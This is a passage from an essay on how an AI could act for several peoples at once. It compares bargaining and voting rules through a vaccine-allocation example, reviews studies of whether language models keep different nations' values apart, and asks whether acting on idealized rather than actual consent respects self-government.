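Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) considers two or more parties, possibly states, that want to build one machine to act for all of them. It proves that when the parties hold different beliefs, a fixed weighted sum can miss agreements that every party would prefer.

Suppose, leaving C aside, that A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a new variant will appear, while B thinks the chance is 10 per cent. They could agree to adopt X if the variant appears and Y if it does not. Both would accept this over Z because each is confident of getting their preferred option. A expects 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92 from the agreement and B expects 0.93, whereas Z would give each of them 0.6.

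According to *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a machine that gets the parties the best available deal must use each party's own beliefs to judge how well that party will do, and then give more weight to the parties whose beliefs predict events better. If A and B start with equal weights and the variant appears, A's weight becomes nine times B's.

This deal treats the peoples as separate in their beliefs as well as their values, and each has agreed to it in advance. But it is hard to reconcile with Weiler's idea that a people must be able to renew or withdraw its consent. After a few wrong predictions, B would have almost no influence, including over the lives of children born after the deal. If idealization gives all peoples the same knowledge, most of their differences in belief should disappear, leaving less reason to bet. The more the idealized peoples still disagree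 about facts in an AI's model of them, the more reason there is to doubt the idealization.

### Bargaining from the fallback

The American mathematician John Nash found a rule that needs no common unit. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two equally skilled and fully informed bargainers should agree on. He required that:

- no other available agreement is better for both;
- parties in symmetrical positions gain equally;
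- if the parties would agree on an option, they still agree on it after losing some of the others;
- the units of either party's values make no difference.

Only one rule meets all these conditions, and it extends to any number of parties. Among options that leave nobody worse off than the fallback, it chooses the one with the largest product of gains:

maximise ∏ᵢ (*u*ᵢ(*o*) − *d*ᵢ)

The AI rules out X because C would lose. The product is 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.08 for Y and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 for Z, so the AI chooses Z. Doubling B's numbers doubles both products, so the choice stays the same. Nash also let the parties choose a lottery between options, but no lottery beats Z here.

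Equal gains are not the aim, because without a common unit nobody could tell whether two gains are equal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small things such as a book, a ball and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 by Nash's numbers, but this doesn't show that Bill gained more, because Jack's numbers might be on a smaller scale.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four conditions gives a different unique solution, in which each side gets, as far as possible, the same share of its best possible result. Z also does well by that standard, since it gives A and B each 60 per cent of their best result and C all of its own, while Y gives A only 20 per cent. The designers' choice of conditions would matter more if the options were more closely matched.

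The rule is attractive for demoicrats because it keeps each people's values separate until the last step, and no majority can push C below its fallback. But C's 10 million members count as much as A's 60 million, so the rule again rewards a people for splitting. If B divided into three peoples with the same values, Z's product would fall to about 0.065 and Y would win with 0.08. The designers could reduce this reward by raising each gain to a power that matches the people's share of the population. The weighted rule would still select Z in the original example.

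A rule that ignores units also ignores how much is at stake. If Y would save thousands of lives in B while Z would only shorten queues in A, the product would not reflect the difference. The rule still leaves an incentive to lie. B would gain nothing by exaggerating all its values, but it could pretend that Z was worse for it than having no agreement, which would leave Y as the only option.

### Unanimity against the fallback

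A more cautious rule allows the AI to act only if every people would gain:

*u*ᵢ(*o*) > *d*ᵢ for every people *i*

This bars X and allows both Y and Z, but it gives no way to choose between them. If the peoples adopt Y first, B will refuse to move to Z, and if they adopt Z first, A will refuse to move to Y.

Unanimity is closely related to Nash's rule. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that Nash's other conditions still lead to his rule if we replace his requirement that no other agreement be better for both sides with a requirement that each side gain from the agreement. A demoicrat who shares Bellamy's view that joint decisions should leave every people better off, and accepts Nash's other conditions, therefore arrives at Nash's rule. Anyone who finds the result too generous to small peoples has to reject one of those conditions,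 most likely the one about symmetry.

Unanimity gives each people the firmest protection against the others' decisions, but it also lets any of them block a decision the rest need. During an epidemic, people die without an agreement while governments argue. A people that can tolerate that outcome can demand almost anything from the rest, as Hungary did over the loan to Ukraine.

Letting a people opt out of a shared decision can help. In April 2021 most EU governments agreed to give up part of an early delivery of Covid-19 vaccine to the countries that were shortest of it. Austria, Czechia and Slovenia declined and kept their full shares by population. An AI could also let a people opt out when the thing being decided can be divided, as vaccine doses can, but not when the decision is whether to close a shared airport.

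### Double majority and the order of proposals

Under a double majority, a proposal replaces the current rule if more than half of the peoples prefer it and those peoples have more than half of the population. The EU Council's higher thresholds would give the same results:

| Proposal | Supporters | Share of peoples | Share of population | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X replaces the fallback | A, B | 2 of 3 | 90% | Passes |
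| Y replaces the fallback | A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 100% | Passes |
| Z replaces the fallback | A, B, C | 3 of 3 | 100% | Passes |
| Z replaces Y | A, C | 2 of 3 | 70% | Passes |
| X replaces Z | A | 1 of 3 | 60% | Fails |
| Z replaces X | B, C | 2 of 3 | 40% | Fails |

X and Z can each replace the fallback, but neither can replace the other, so whichever the peoples adopt first will stay. If A controls the agenda and proposes X first, B will accept it because it prefers X to nothing, and C is left with a rule that harms it. If C proposes Z first, A can never get X.

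B could anticipate this and vote against X, hoping to get Z next. A could likewise block Z and hold out for X, since nothing passes without A's 60 per cent. The outcome then depends on who can better bear the delay.

The outcome can depend on which proposals are listed as well as on their order. Conitzer and colleagues describe a group in which 52 per cent prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. Somebody points out that the Chinese restaurant has two floors and lists each floor as a separate option. The Chinese restaurant's supporters split evenly between the floors, so the Indian restaurant wins if the group picks the option with the most first choices. Conitzer and colleagues note that a scoring method implicit in some current AI training is badly vulnerable to such near-duplicates.

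An AI could compare every pair of proposals at once instead of taking them one at a time. It would find that X and Z are undefeated, and would then need a way to choose between them. It could pick the one with the larger product of gains, which is Z. Another safeguard is for joint rules to expire, as the EU's sanctions do. When X expired, its supporters would have to win again against the fallback, and B would have another chance to insist on Z.

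The double majority lets the AI act against one people's wishes while preventing the largest people from acting alone. But, like the weighted sum, it can leave C worse off than it would be with no agreement. A floor would fix this, for instance by barring any option that leaves a people far below its fallback.

Counting persons directly would also protect C. The table assumes that everyone in A prefers X. If a third of A's members preferred Z, 60 per cent of all persons and two of the three peoples would want Z, and Z could replace X. That minority inside A might be C's best ally, but it would have no influence if the AI used only A's average.

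### A parliament with a mistaken idea of the rules

Newberry and Ord propose a different way to find compromises, a moral parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to how likely a person thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that a lottery will decide the outcome. Because they expect each option's chance of winning to equal its share of the votes, even a large majority has a reason to offer the others something. The parliament actually adopts the option with the most votes, to avoid picking one that hardly anyone supports. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the idea, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) later applied bargaining theory to it.

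If peoples take the place of the theories, A has 60 delegates, B 30 and C 10. If all delegates vote for their favourite, the supposed lottery gives X a 60 per cent chance, Y 30 per cent and Z 10 per cent. The expected value for A is then 0.72, so it has no reason to settle for Z, which is worth 0.6 to it. X wins with 60 votes and C suffers. If Z were worth 0.8 to A instead, all three peoples would do better by voting for Z. The parliament therefore finds compromises that the majority likes almost as much as its own favourite, but it does little for a small people when a compromise would require the majority to give up more.

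The rule is also odd because it works only if the delegates misunderstand it. Newberry and Ord can stipulate this misunderstanding because their delegates are imaginary. The delegates an AI modelled for a people would be imaginary too, but the people would eventually learn how the system had decided and might reasonably feel tricked.

The paper also discusses how many decisions the parliament should take at once. If it takes each decision separately, delegates cannot concede something minor in exchange for something they care about, and the result may be worse for everyone. If it takes all decisions together, the problem becomes too complicated to solve. Suppose the three peoples must also settle fishing rights, and C's preferred rule is worth 0.8 to C, −0.1 to A and 0 to B. Combining X with C's fishing rule gives A 0.9, B 0.3 and C 0.3, so all three gain and the package would pass even if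 unanimity were required.

The 11 EU states that want governments to stop linking unrelated matters would presumably object to such packages. But C accepts compensation for a loss the vaccine rule would cause, whereas Hungary blocked a loan to win a dispute about a pipeline. An AI could allow trades like C's if it checked that each people would really lose from the decision it opposed.

### When one people can walk away

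So far the fallback has been equally bad for everyone. Suppose A now signs contracts with the main vaccine factories before the talks end. Its fallback rises to 0.7, and because fewer doses remain for the others, theirs falls to −0.2. The options themselves have not changed, but X would now leave C worse off than no agreement, and Y and Z would leave A worse off. No single option benefits all three peoples:

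| Rule | Result when every fallback is 0 | Result after A buys ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, by population | X | X |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | Z | Z, though A would do better alone |
| Nash bargaining | Z | No single option, but a lottery between X and Z |
| Unanimity | Y or Z, whichever comes first | Nothing |
| Double majority | X or Z, whichever comes first | X |

Under a double majority, only X can now replace the fallback, because A would block both Y and Z. Before the purchase, B and C had a chance of getting Z, and A has removed that chance without casting a vote.

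Nash's rule can still reach an agreement if the peoples accept a lottery between X and Z, or apply X to some deliveries and Z to the rest and value that mixture as they would the lottery. The product is largest when X is weighted at about 46 per cent, which gives A an expected value of 0.79, B 0.46 and C 0.04. C began with a rule worth 0.5 to it and has lost nearly all of that value, even though the options, the populations and everyone's idealized values have not changed.

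This pressure does not affect the weighted sum, because the sum ignores the fallback. For the same reason, the weighted sum cannot keep A in the agreement. With equal weights, A would get 0.6 by staying and 0.7 by leaving.

Nash limited his theory to cases where neither side can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent. A's contracts break that condition, since they make B and C worse off whether or not they agree. A fallback that one people has created by harming the others is a poor starting point for a fair bargain. In demoicratic terms, the resulting agreement would reflect domination, even though it looked like consent. Rich countries put others in a similar position during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they reserved a large share of the early doses before COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, could buy many.

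The designers could therefore tell the AI to measure gains from the situation before any people acted at the others' expense. Nash's rule would then choose Z again. But someone would have to judge which advantages count as harm. If A had a better fallback because it had spent decades building its own laboratories, B and C could hardly complain that they had not built their own. Even with this baseline, A might still leave. The AI could also refuse to help any people worsen the others' fallback during negotiations, but that would restrain A only if A had no other system to use. A people that controls its own powerful AI could weaken the others just as one that controls the factories could.

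### Leaving each people its own answer

All these rules produce losers, or stop the AI from acting, because the peoples are choosing a single package. Mutual recognition makes the package smaller. The pool has to decide how many doses each people receives, since a dose that goes to A cannot go to C. It does not have to decide who inside C gets vaccinated first, whether vaccination is compulsory, or whether pharmacists may give the injections.

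An option then has a shared part, *s*, and a local part for each people, *l*₁ to *l*ₙ. The AI applies the joint rule only to *s*, and takes each *l*ᵢ from that people's own idealized values, *V*ᵢ. Suppose C objected to X mostly because of the order of vaccination, and choosing its own order would raise X's value to C from −0.5 to 0.1. X would now leave nobody worse off than the original fallback. After A bought ahead, no single option left all three better off than having no agreement, but X now would. Recognition would not make Z any less fair than X, and Nash's rule would still choose Z at the original fallback. But recognition would make a wrong choice of rule much less harmful.

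Konya and colleagues similarly think an AI system should follow the will of the people it affects, which means all of humanity if it affects everybody. Conitzer and colleagues consider going further and giving each country its own AI, trained on its citizens' feedback. They warn that separate AIs with different goals would still have to deal with one another and might come into conflict. They also doubt that a state whose decisions affect all its citizens, such as the United States, could use two systems without in effect dividing the country. Separate systems would therefore still need a common rule for deciding shared matters.

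Recognition also creates shared matters. When people travel, one country has to decide whether to accept a vaccine that another has approved. From July 2021, EU countries that relaxed restrictions for vaccinated travellers had to include everyone who had received a vaccine approved for the whole Union. Each could choose whether to accept other vaccines, such as the Russian and Chinese ones that Hungary was using. The governments had agreed on a common minimum and left the rest to each people, as they had often done for goods since *Cassis de Dijon*.

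The peoples can disagree about which matters are shared and which are local. A could argue that C's order of vaccination lets the virus spread and so concerns everyone, and sometimes A would be right. If the AI settled such disputes by majority, A and B could bring more and more of C's affairs under the joint rule, but if C alone decided, it could spread disease and call that a local matter. In the EU, the peoples agree unanimously by treaty on which subjects they share, and a court decides disputed cases. With an AI, the peoples could agree on a list of shared matters in advance, and the system could treat anything not on the list as local unless it found evidence of serious harm to another people.

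## Can today's AI systems keep the values of several peoples apart?

All the rules for joint decisions depend on the AI already having a separate account of what each people values. Nobody has built a system that idealizes values, but researchers have tested whether a language model can reproduce what different peoples say they value without blending their values together. A model that cannot do this is unlikely to manage the harder task of idealizing them.

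### How researchers measure a model's values

Most of these researchers use the World Values Survey. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart started it in 1981, and it now covers more than 120 societies, according to *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025). Researchers give a language model the survey's questions and numbered answer options, then compare its answers with those of each national sample.

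A common measure is how close two answers lie on the scale:

*S* = 1 − |*a* − *b*| / (*n* − 1)

Here *a* and *b* are the two answers and *n* is the number of options. One question is how much you trust people of another nationality, with four options from "trust completely" to "do not trust at all". If the model picks the second option and a respondent picks the third, *S* is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. Researchers average *S* over many questions and respondents to get a score for a country.

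Others place the model on a map. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces ten survey items to two scores. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. The items include happiness, national pride, the importance of God, and views on abortion and homosexuality. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores, so the map shows which countries a model is near but not how much the people within each country disagree.

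None of this measures extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky's Fred asks for box A because he wrongly believes it holds the diamond, and an AI that reproduced his answers perfectly would still give him box A. Survey answers are therefore at best a starting point for idealization.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, point out that models have very probably seen the survey's questions and published results during training. A model may therefore score well by recalling those results, which would be little help with a question that no survey has asked. They also cite research that found the survey's value scales hard to compare across countries outside the advanced post-industrial democracies.

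The form of the question also matters. In *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer 72 two-option questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the national sample, its score for China was 0.60 when it just chose an option and 0.68 when it reasoned first. When it was asked to write something on the subject, such as an editorial or a social media post, 40 per cent of its texts for China fitted neither option. People seldom ask an AI to choose between fixed options, so tests that do this are the least like ordinary use.

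### Which peoples do models resemble?

In *Cultural Incongruencies in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Prabhakaran, Qadri and Hutchinson argued that AI systems carry the cultural values of the few countries where companies develop them. They warned that such systems could erase other cultures by leaving them out or reducing them to caricature, for instance if an image generator always drew a mosque to represent Islam. They proposed a research agenda but measured nothing themselves. Later studies added measurements. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared models with the World Values Survey and found that they matched opinion reasonably well in only a few countries.

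Wightman and colleagues studied Europe, a natural first case for demoicracy. They used European Social Survey interviews with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, conducted in 2023 and 2024. They asked ten models 47 of the survey's questions, 20 times each, and compared each model's most frequent answers with every respondent's answers. The models came from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek.

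The models came closest to Swedes and were furthest from Bulgarians. Scandinavian and central European countries generally scored high, and some Balkan and Baltic countries scored low. The gap between Sweden and Bulgaria was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the widest gap between social groups in the study, between Protestants and Muslims, was 0.05. Richer and better educated people also scored higher, but this did not explain the differences between countries, which barely changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of ages, incomes, education and other traits.

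The overall scores, which ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, are harder to interpret because the two highest-scoring models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral's large model, also tended to choose the middle of the scale. The middle is never more than half the scale away from anyone's answer, so a model that hardly takes a position can score fairly well and avoid offending most peoples without representing any of them.

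A low score is not always a fault either. Some questions concerned gender equality and same-sex couples, and most models refused to answer these or supported equal rights. Wightman and colleagues suspect that this explains much of the gap between the models' answers and those of religious respondents. Kazeev and Phan, who do not want an AI to reproduce every majority's present values, would not object to that gap. But an AI that draws on separate sources needs information about what Bulgarians think before it can work out what they would think on reflection, and a model that gives the same answers for everyone does not provide it.

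Country alone explained between 7 and 28 per cent of the variation in how well a model matched individual respondents, about as much as 15 social characteristics combined. On the 21 questions about basic personal values, country explained much less for most models. This fits survey research on people, in which nationality matters more for some subjects than for others.

### Telling one model whom to represent

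The easiest way to build several peoples' values into an AI system is to tell a single model which people to represent. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of doing so. The researchers asked four models 101 questions from the World Values Survey and looked at 13 combinations of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan or Spanish in Mexico. The baseline was each model's answer to the plain question in English. The table shows how much closer each method brought the model to the national sample, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means the model moved further away.

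| Model | Question in the local language | "I am from Jordan" | "Answer as if you are from Jordan" | "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Translating the question had little effect, and made three of the four models slightly worse. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* had reported that language can strongly steer models towards a country's opinions. The two studies used different questions and models, which may explain the difference. Language is also a poor way to identify a people, since Argentines, Colombians and Mexicans all answered in Spanish.

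Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models. GPT-5.4's average distance from the national samples fell from 0.343 to 0.270, about four fifths of its original size. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because the study compared a single answer from the model with the whole spread of answers in a country. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, either answer is 0.5 away from it. Gemini's slightly better result is less impressive than it looks, because it gave a usable answer to only 79 per cent of the questions when asked for a prediction.

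The advantage of prediction over role play helps an AI that keeps a separate basis for each people, because it needs to know what Jordanians value but doesn't need to pretend to be Jordanian.

The models did best where a people differs sharply from English-speaking countries on a well-known subject. The gains were largest for places such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and for questions about religion. They were small for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's predictions for these three were worse than its plain answers. Trust in institutions was especially hard to predict: GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated Indians' trust and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that the models have a coarse but useful picture of each culture. These results are discouraging for a union like the EU, because most of its peoples resemble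 one another more than any of them resembles Jordan, and they often disagree about how institutions should work.

This design separates the sources only by a sentence or two in the prompt, the text the model receives. Everything else is shared, including the training data and the model's internal settings, so any habit the model has will show up in its answers for every people.

Developers can try to strengthen the distinctions by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned six fairly small models on World Values Survey answers from 14 countries. They then asked each model to answer as particular people, described by traits such as country, age, class and education. They measured how well the answers matched those of real respondents and how much the answers differed between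 imagined people from different countries.

After the training, the match improved for every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points out of 100, but the differences between countries in the models' answers shrank sharply. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 for diversity before the training and no higher than 11 afterwards, while real respondents scored 37.9. One model, Gemma 2, scored 0.5 in one version, so it gave practically the same answers for a Nigerian as for a Russian.

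The question about trusting people of another nationality shows how this can happen. Among the real respondents, 54 per cent said they trusted such people somewhat. After fine-tuning, nearly all the models answered "do not trust very much" every time. That answer is within one step of what 96 per cent of respondents said, so it is a safe guess for anyone. Zhang and colleagues also describe a Nigerian respondent with less common views. This person's match with the models fell in every model family, in one case from 51.5 to 37.6, even though the average match improved.

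The human figure of 37.9 overstates the distance between peoples, since it compares individuals, who also disagree with their compatriots. The models were small and the researchers used one training method, so larger models may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the underlying cause is that fine-tuning squeezes cultural information into a narrow part of the network, but they do not claim to have proved it. The result still suggests that developers could reward a system for merging peoples if they judged it only by how well it matched each people on average.

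### When agents of different cultures meet

A developer might instead run several copies of a model, called agents, and have each represent a different people. The demoicratic design for idealization is similar, since each people hears the others' arguments but decides its own response. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents stay different in *Beyond Alignment*. Some of these researchers also worked on the fine-tuning study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

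In the main experiment, five agents answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey as a typical Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealander. For two agents with answers *x* and *y*, the researchers measured the distance

*D*(*x*, *y*) = √(Σₖ (*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ)²) / √(Σₖ Δₖ²)

where Δₖ is the largest possible difference on question *k*. They averaged this over all pairs of agents and multiplied it by 100, so that 0 means identical answers and 100 means opposite extremes on every question. For comparison, they calculated the same figure from the most common answer in each of the five countries.

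The human diversity score was 44.1. Among the 18 models tested, the most diverse group of agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored 36.1. GPT-5.4 scored 25.1, lower than two older and smaller OpenAI models, so better models do not automatically preserve more differences. Some of the measured diversity was noise, because a model does not always give the same answer twice. When all five agents were Chinese, nine of the models still scored between 4.6 and 15.2.

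The human figure may be too high as well. It treats a country where 51 per cent hold a view as if everyone held it, so small differences between averages can become opposite majorities. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's single answer is not quite comparable to the majority answer among thousands of people. But the gap also widened as they added more cultures, up to 19, as one would expect if the model has only a few distinct sets of values for foreign cultures.

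The researchers then let the agents interact. Before answering a question again, each agent saw the others' previous answers, labelled by culture, with a note that it could consider them. Diversity fell in every group tested, by an average of 1.3 points after one round, and no group recovered its original level over five rounds. Some psychologists expect the opposite in people, that contact with outsiders makes them emphasise what is distinctive about their own group. The agents' answers generally came to match their own countries a little better.

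A loss of 1.3 points is small, and peoples that listen to one another should sometimes change their minds, as Nicolaïdis hopes they will. But these agents saw only which options the others had chosen, not their reasons, so arguments cannot have persuaded them, and their convergence looks more like conformity. An AI that used such agents to predict how peoples would influence one another might report an agreement that came from the model's tendency to go along with the group.

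Xu and colleagues also had agents choose four public projects out of 13 to fund. A diverse group of five spread its votes over many more kinds of project than a group with similar answers. But the two groups represented different countries, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of diversity.

### A general model with community models

The sources are further apart if each has its own model. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced an influential version of this idea, in which a large general model works with several small ones. The researchers made each small model by fine-tuning a copy of the same starting model on texts from one community. When a user asks something, every community model writes a comment. The large model can then use the comments in three ways:

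- It summarises them all in one answer that covers the range of views.
- It picks the comment that best fits a perspective the user has asked for, and answers in its light.
- It works out how likely each possible answer is in the light of each comment, and adds the results together with weights, for instance by population.

The six communities in the main tests were readers of news and social media from the left, centre and right, which are closer to political camps within one public than to separate peoples. The method increased the range of values that answers covered by an average of 68.5 per cent compared with the alternatives. Developers can also add a model for a neglected community without retraining the others. This is the method's main attraction for demoicrats, because one people could correct its own model without changing its neighbours'.

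The communities' values can still mix, both in the small models and in the large one. All six community models began as copies of one small model from Mistral, and a modest amount of extra text may not remove what they have in common. The large model then reads every comment and writes the reply. If it misrepresents one community's comments, or summarises them less well than another's, the user will not see what was lost. The third method keeps the communities separate for longest, but it then adds them up by weight, so a small one can be outweighed.

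*Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applies the modular idea to national cultures, but with less separation between the modules. Its "experts" all share one unchanged model and differ only in a short string of numbers, placed before the text, that steers the model's answers. A router picks the experts closest to the user's background and topic, and a single model merges their answers into one reply.

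The reported alignment score rose from 0.208 to 0.820. This score is the share of the chosen experts whose culture appears on a list of relevant cultures, which another part of the same system draws up. It shows that the router usually calls the experts it is supposed to call, but it doesn't measure whether a Kenyan would recognise the Kenyan expert's views.

### Separate national models

The third design gives each people a model that its own institutions train and control. Switzerland has gone further with this than most countries. In 2025 the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model with versions of 8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They published the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*), so Swiss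 institutions can change the model without asking a foreign company, and outsiders can check how it was trained.

This is a much firmer separation than a prompt or a community model provides, but it lies more in who controls the model than in what the model has learned. Apertus learned from 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, taken from the public web in 1,811 languages. About 60 per cent of the data is English. The project has collected possible Swiss sources but has not yet used them in this main stage of training. Swiss material is added later, through extra training examples in Romansh, the smallest of the national languages, and a Swiss AI Charter. The developers wanted to serve users around the world, particularly those whose languages other developers neglect, so they did not set out to build a model of Swiss values.

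Models from different countries may turn out much alike. Wightman and colleagues found that the American, French and Chinese models were all closer to roughly the same groups of Europeans than to others. Xu and colleagues tried all 1.9 million ways of assigning one of their 18 models to each of the five cultures. The most diverse mixture added only 1.7 points and stayed well below the human figure. Using several companies' models added some variety, but far less than exists among the peoples themselves.

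Wedgwood and colleagues tested three local models against the four general ones. None of them predicted its own region's answers better than GPT-5.4 or Gemini:

- Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, moved slightly away from respondents in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco when asked to predict their answers (−0.022), while all four general models moved closer.
- A small version of YandexGPT, from Russia, gained 0.010 on Russian answers, against 0.081 for GPT-5.4. It did a little better than GPT-5.4 when asked to answer as a Russian.
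- Airavata, an Indian model for Hindi, gained 0.031, about the same as Claude but far less than Gemini's 0.108.

The local models were much smaller, so the comparison is weak evidence about what a rich country could achieve. It is still some evidence against assuming that a model represents a people well because local developers built it. Airavata is also only partly local, since its developers started from a model based on Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released. Jais serves speakers of Arabic, a language shared by more than twenty countries, so it has the same difficulty as a general model in telling one people from another.

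A people could train a model from scratch on its own texts alone, so that the sources would hardly mix. But few peoples have written enough to train a capable model, and the result might be too weak to use. The Sámi, for instance, would have to start from a general model and accept some of what it has learned from others.

### Testing separation directly

Nearly all these experiments compare models with national samples, so they treat states as peoples. Catalans, Roma and Sámi do not appear in them as groups with values of their own. Wedgwood and colleagues' Canadian sample, made up of people interviewed in French, comes closest to an exception, and it was among the samples where the models improved least. The samples also become outdated. The Ukrainian answers used by Xu and colleagues predate Russia's full-scale invasion, so a model that matched them exactly would describe Ukrainians as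 they were before years of war.

Surveys can still show that a system has failed. If it gives the same answers for Nigerians and Russians, no voting rule applied afterwards can protect either of them, because its answers have already erased their differences. A high score is much weaker evidence of success, since a model can get one by giving answers near the middle or by repeating what majorities said years ago.

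A more direct test would change one people's source and see whether the answers for the others stay the same. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by repeating their training without the American and Australian answers. Gemma 2's diversity across all 14 countries fell from 5.7 to 0.5, while two other models became slightly more diverse. Chance may explain part of the change, but the results suggest that sources inside one model are not independent. Community models would be independent until the general model combined their comments, and national models would be fully independent unless they learned from one another's output.

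Even a system that passed could be wrong about every people it represented. A people might reject its own survey answers on reflection, so an AI could match those answers and still misunderstand that people. Members of each people would have to examine the values the AI attributes to them and be able to correct it.

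## Would peoples still govern themselves if an AI acted on their values?

A people that can correct an AI's account of its values still has some control over the AI. But the AI might stand by its account and conclude that the people would agree with it after more thought. In a demoicracy, peoples speak through voters and ministers, ratify or refuse treaties, and can leave. This idealized people can't do any of these things, because it exists only as the AI's prediction of what the real people would want.

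### Would they have agreed if they had thought longer?

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference, from positive freedom, being one's own master. Positive freedom worried him because it can lead us to split a person into a rational self that ought to be in charge and an ignorant self that gets in its way. A ruler can then force someone to do something and claim that the person's real self chose it. Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that this isn't coercion because they would choose the same thing if they were wiser.

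The same can happen to a people. The Danes rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992 and approved it a year later, after the other governments had agreed to exemptions. An AI that modelled the Danes in 1992 might have predicted that most of them would come to accept the treaty, and it would have been partly right. But if the other governments had acted on that prediction, Denmark would have had nothing to bargain with and would probably have got no exemptions.

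Defenders of idealization can reply that votes often express ignorance or haste. Yudkowsky's Fred asks for the wrong box because he is misinformed, as voters can be. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, tries to correct for this with deliberative polls. A random sample of citizens answers some questions, spends a weekend learning about the subject and discussing it in small groups, and then answers again. But *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) points out that the second set of answers describes a hypothetical public, because most citizens never took part.

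The views of such a public can be close to those of the real one or far from them. In Ireland, 64 per cent of an assembly of randomly chosen citizens voted in 2017 to allow abortion for any reason, and 66 per cent of voters voted to lift the constitutional ban the next year. In the Canadian province of Ontario, a similar assembly studied electoral systems for months and recommended a more proportional one by 94 votes to 8, but 63 per cent of voters rejected it in 2007. The assembly may have been the better guide to what Ontarians would think after months of study, yet the province kept its old system. The assembly's members were at least real people who could explain why they had changed their minds, whereas nobody in an idealized people has deliberated.

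Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, argue that designers cannot justify an AI's rules by showing that they are true, because reasonable people disagree about values and nobody can prove which are correct. Democratic approaches try to fill this "justificatory gap" by giving everyone the rules affect a say in them. Idealized consent does not fill it, because it is not meant to identify the correct values and gives nobody a say. Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, similarly separates principles that someone has justified from principles that people have actively endorsed. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes the point through Rousseau's general will, which becomes legitimate when individuals choose to accept it, even if they first wanted something else.

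Ministers also guess at what their peoples want, but voters can tell a minister that he has guessed wrong and remove him. Revel and Pénigaud draw on the French theorist Bernard Manin, who argued that representative government preserves a gap between those who govern and those they govern. Because of this gap, citizens can say that their representatives do not speak for them. If an AI is said to know what citizens really want, their dissent counts as a mistake that the AI has already corrected.

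A better reply is that a people can endorse the procedure. Citizens obey laws they voted against because they accept the elections that produced them, and a people could likewise ratify a system that acts on its idealized values. Steingrüber and Baum note that every such procedure has rules that some people may reasonably reject, but this problem is no worse here than for an ordinary constitution. On Weiler's account of constitutional tolerance, however, a people must also be able to renew or withdraw its consent, and only an actual people can do that.

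### A predicted Yes and an actual No

Suppose three peoples raise livestock and worry that bacteria are becoming resistant to antibiotics. An AI that models each people's idealized values proposes a joint rule that farmers may give antibiotics only to sick animals. It predicts that 70 per cent of one of the peoples, B, would accept the rule on reflection. B holds a referendum, and 56 per cent vote No.

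Anyone who treats idealized consent as decisive would apply the rule in B. If many voters wrongly believed that the rule stopped farmers from treating sick animals, they rejected a different rule from the one proposed. Ignoring the result would then serve them better, just as handing Fred the other box would serve him better.

Anyone who thinks actual consent should decide the matter would leave B out of the rule. Voters may have had reasons besides the misunderstanding. Some doubted that inspectors in people A would enforce the rule, and they may have been right. Others did not want B to take its farm laws from a machine.

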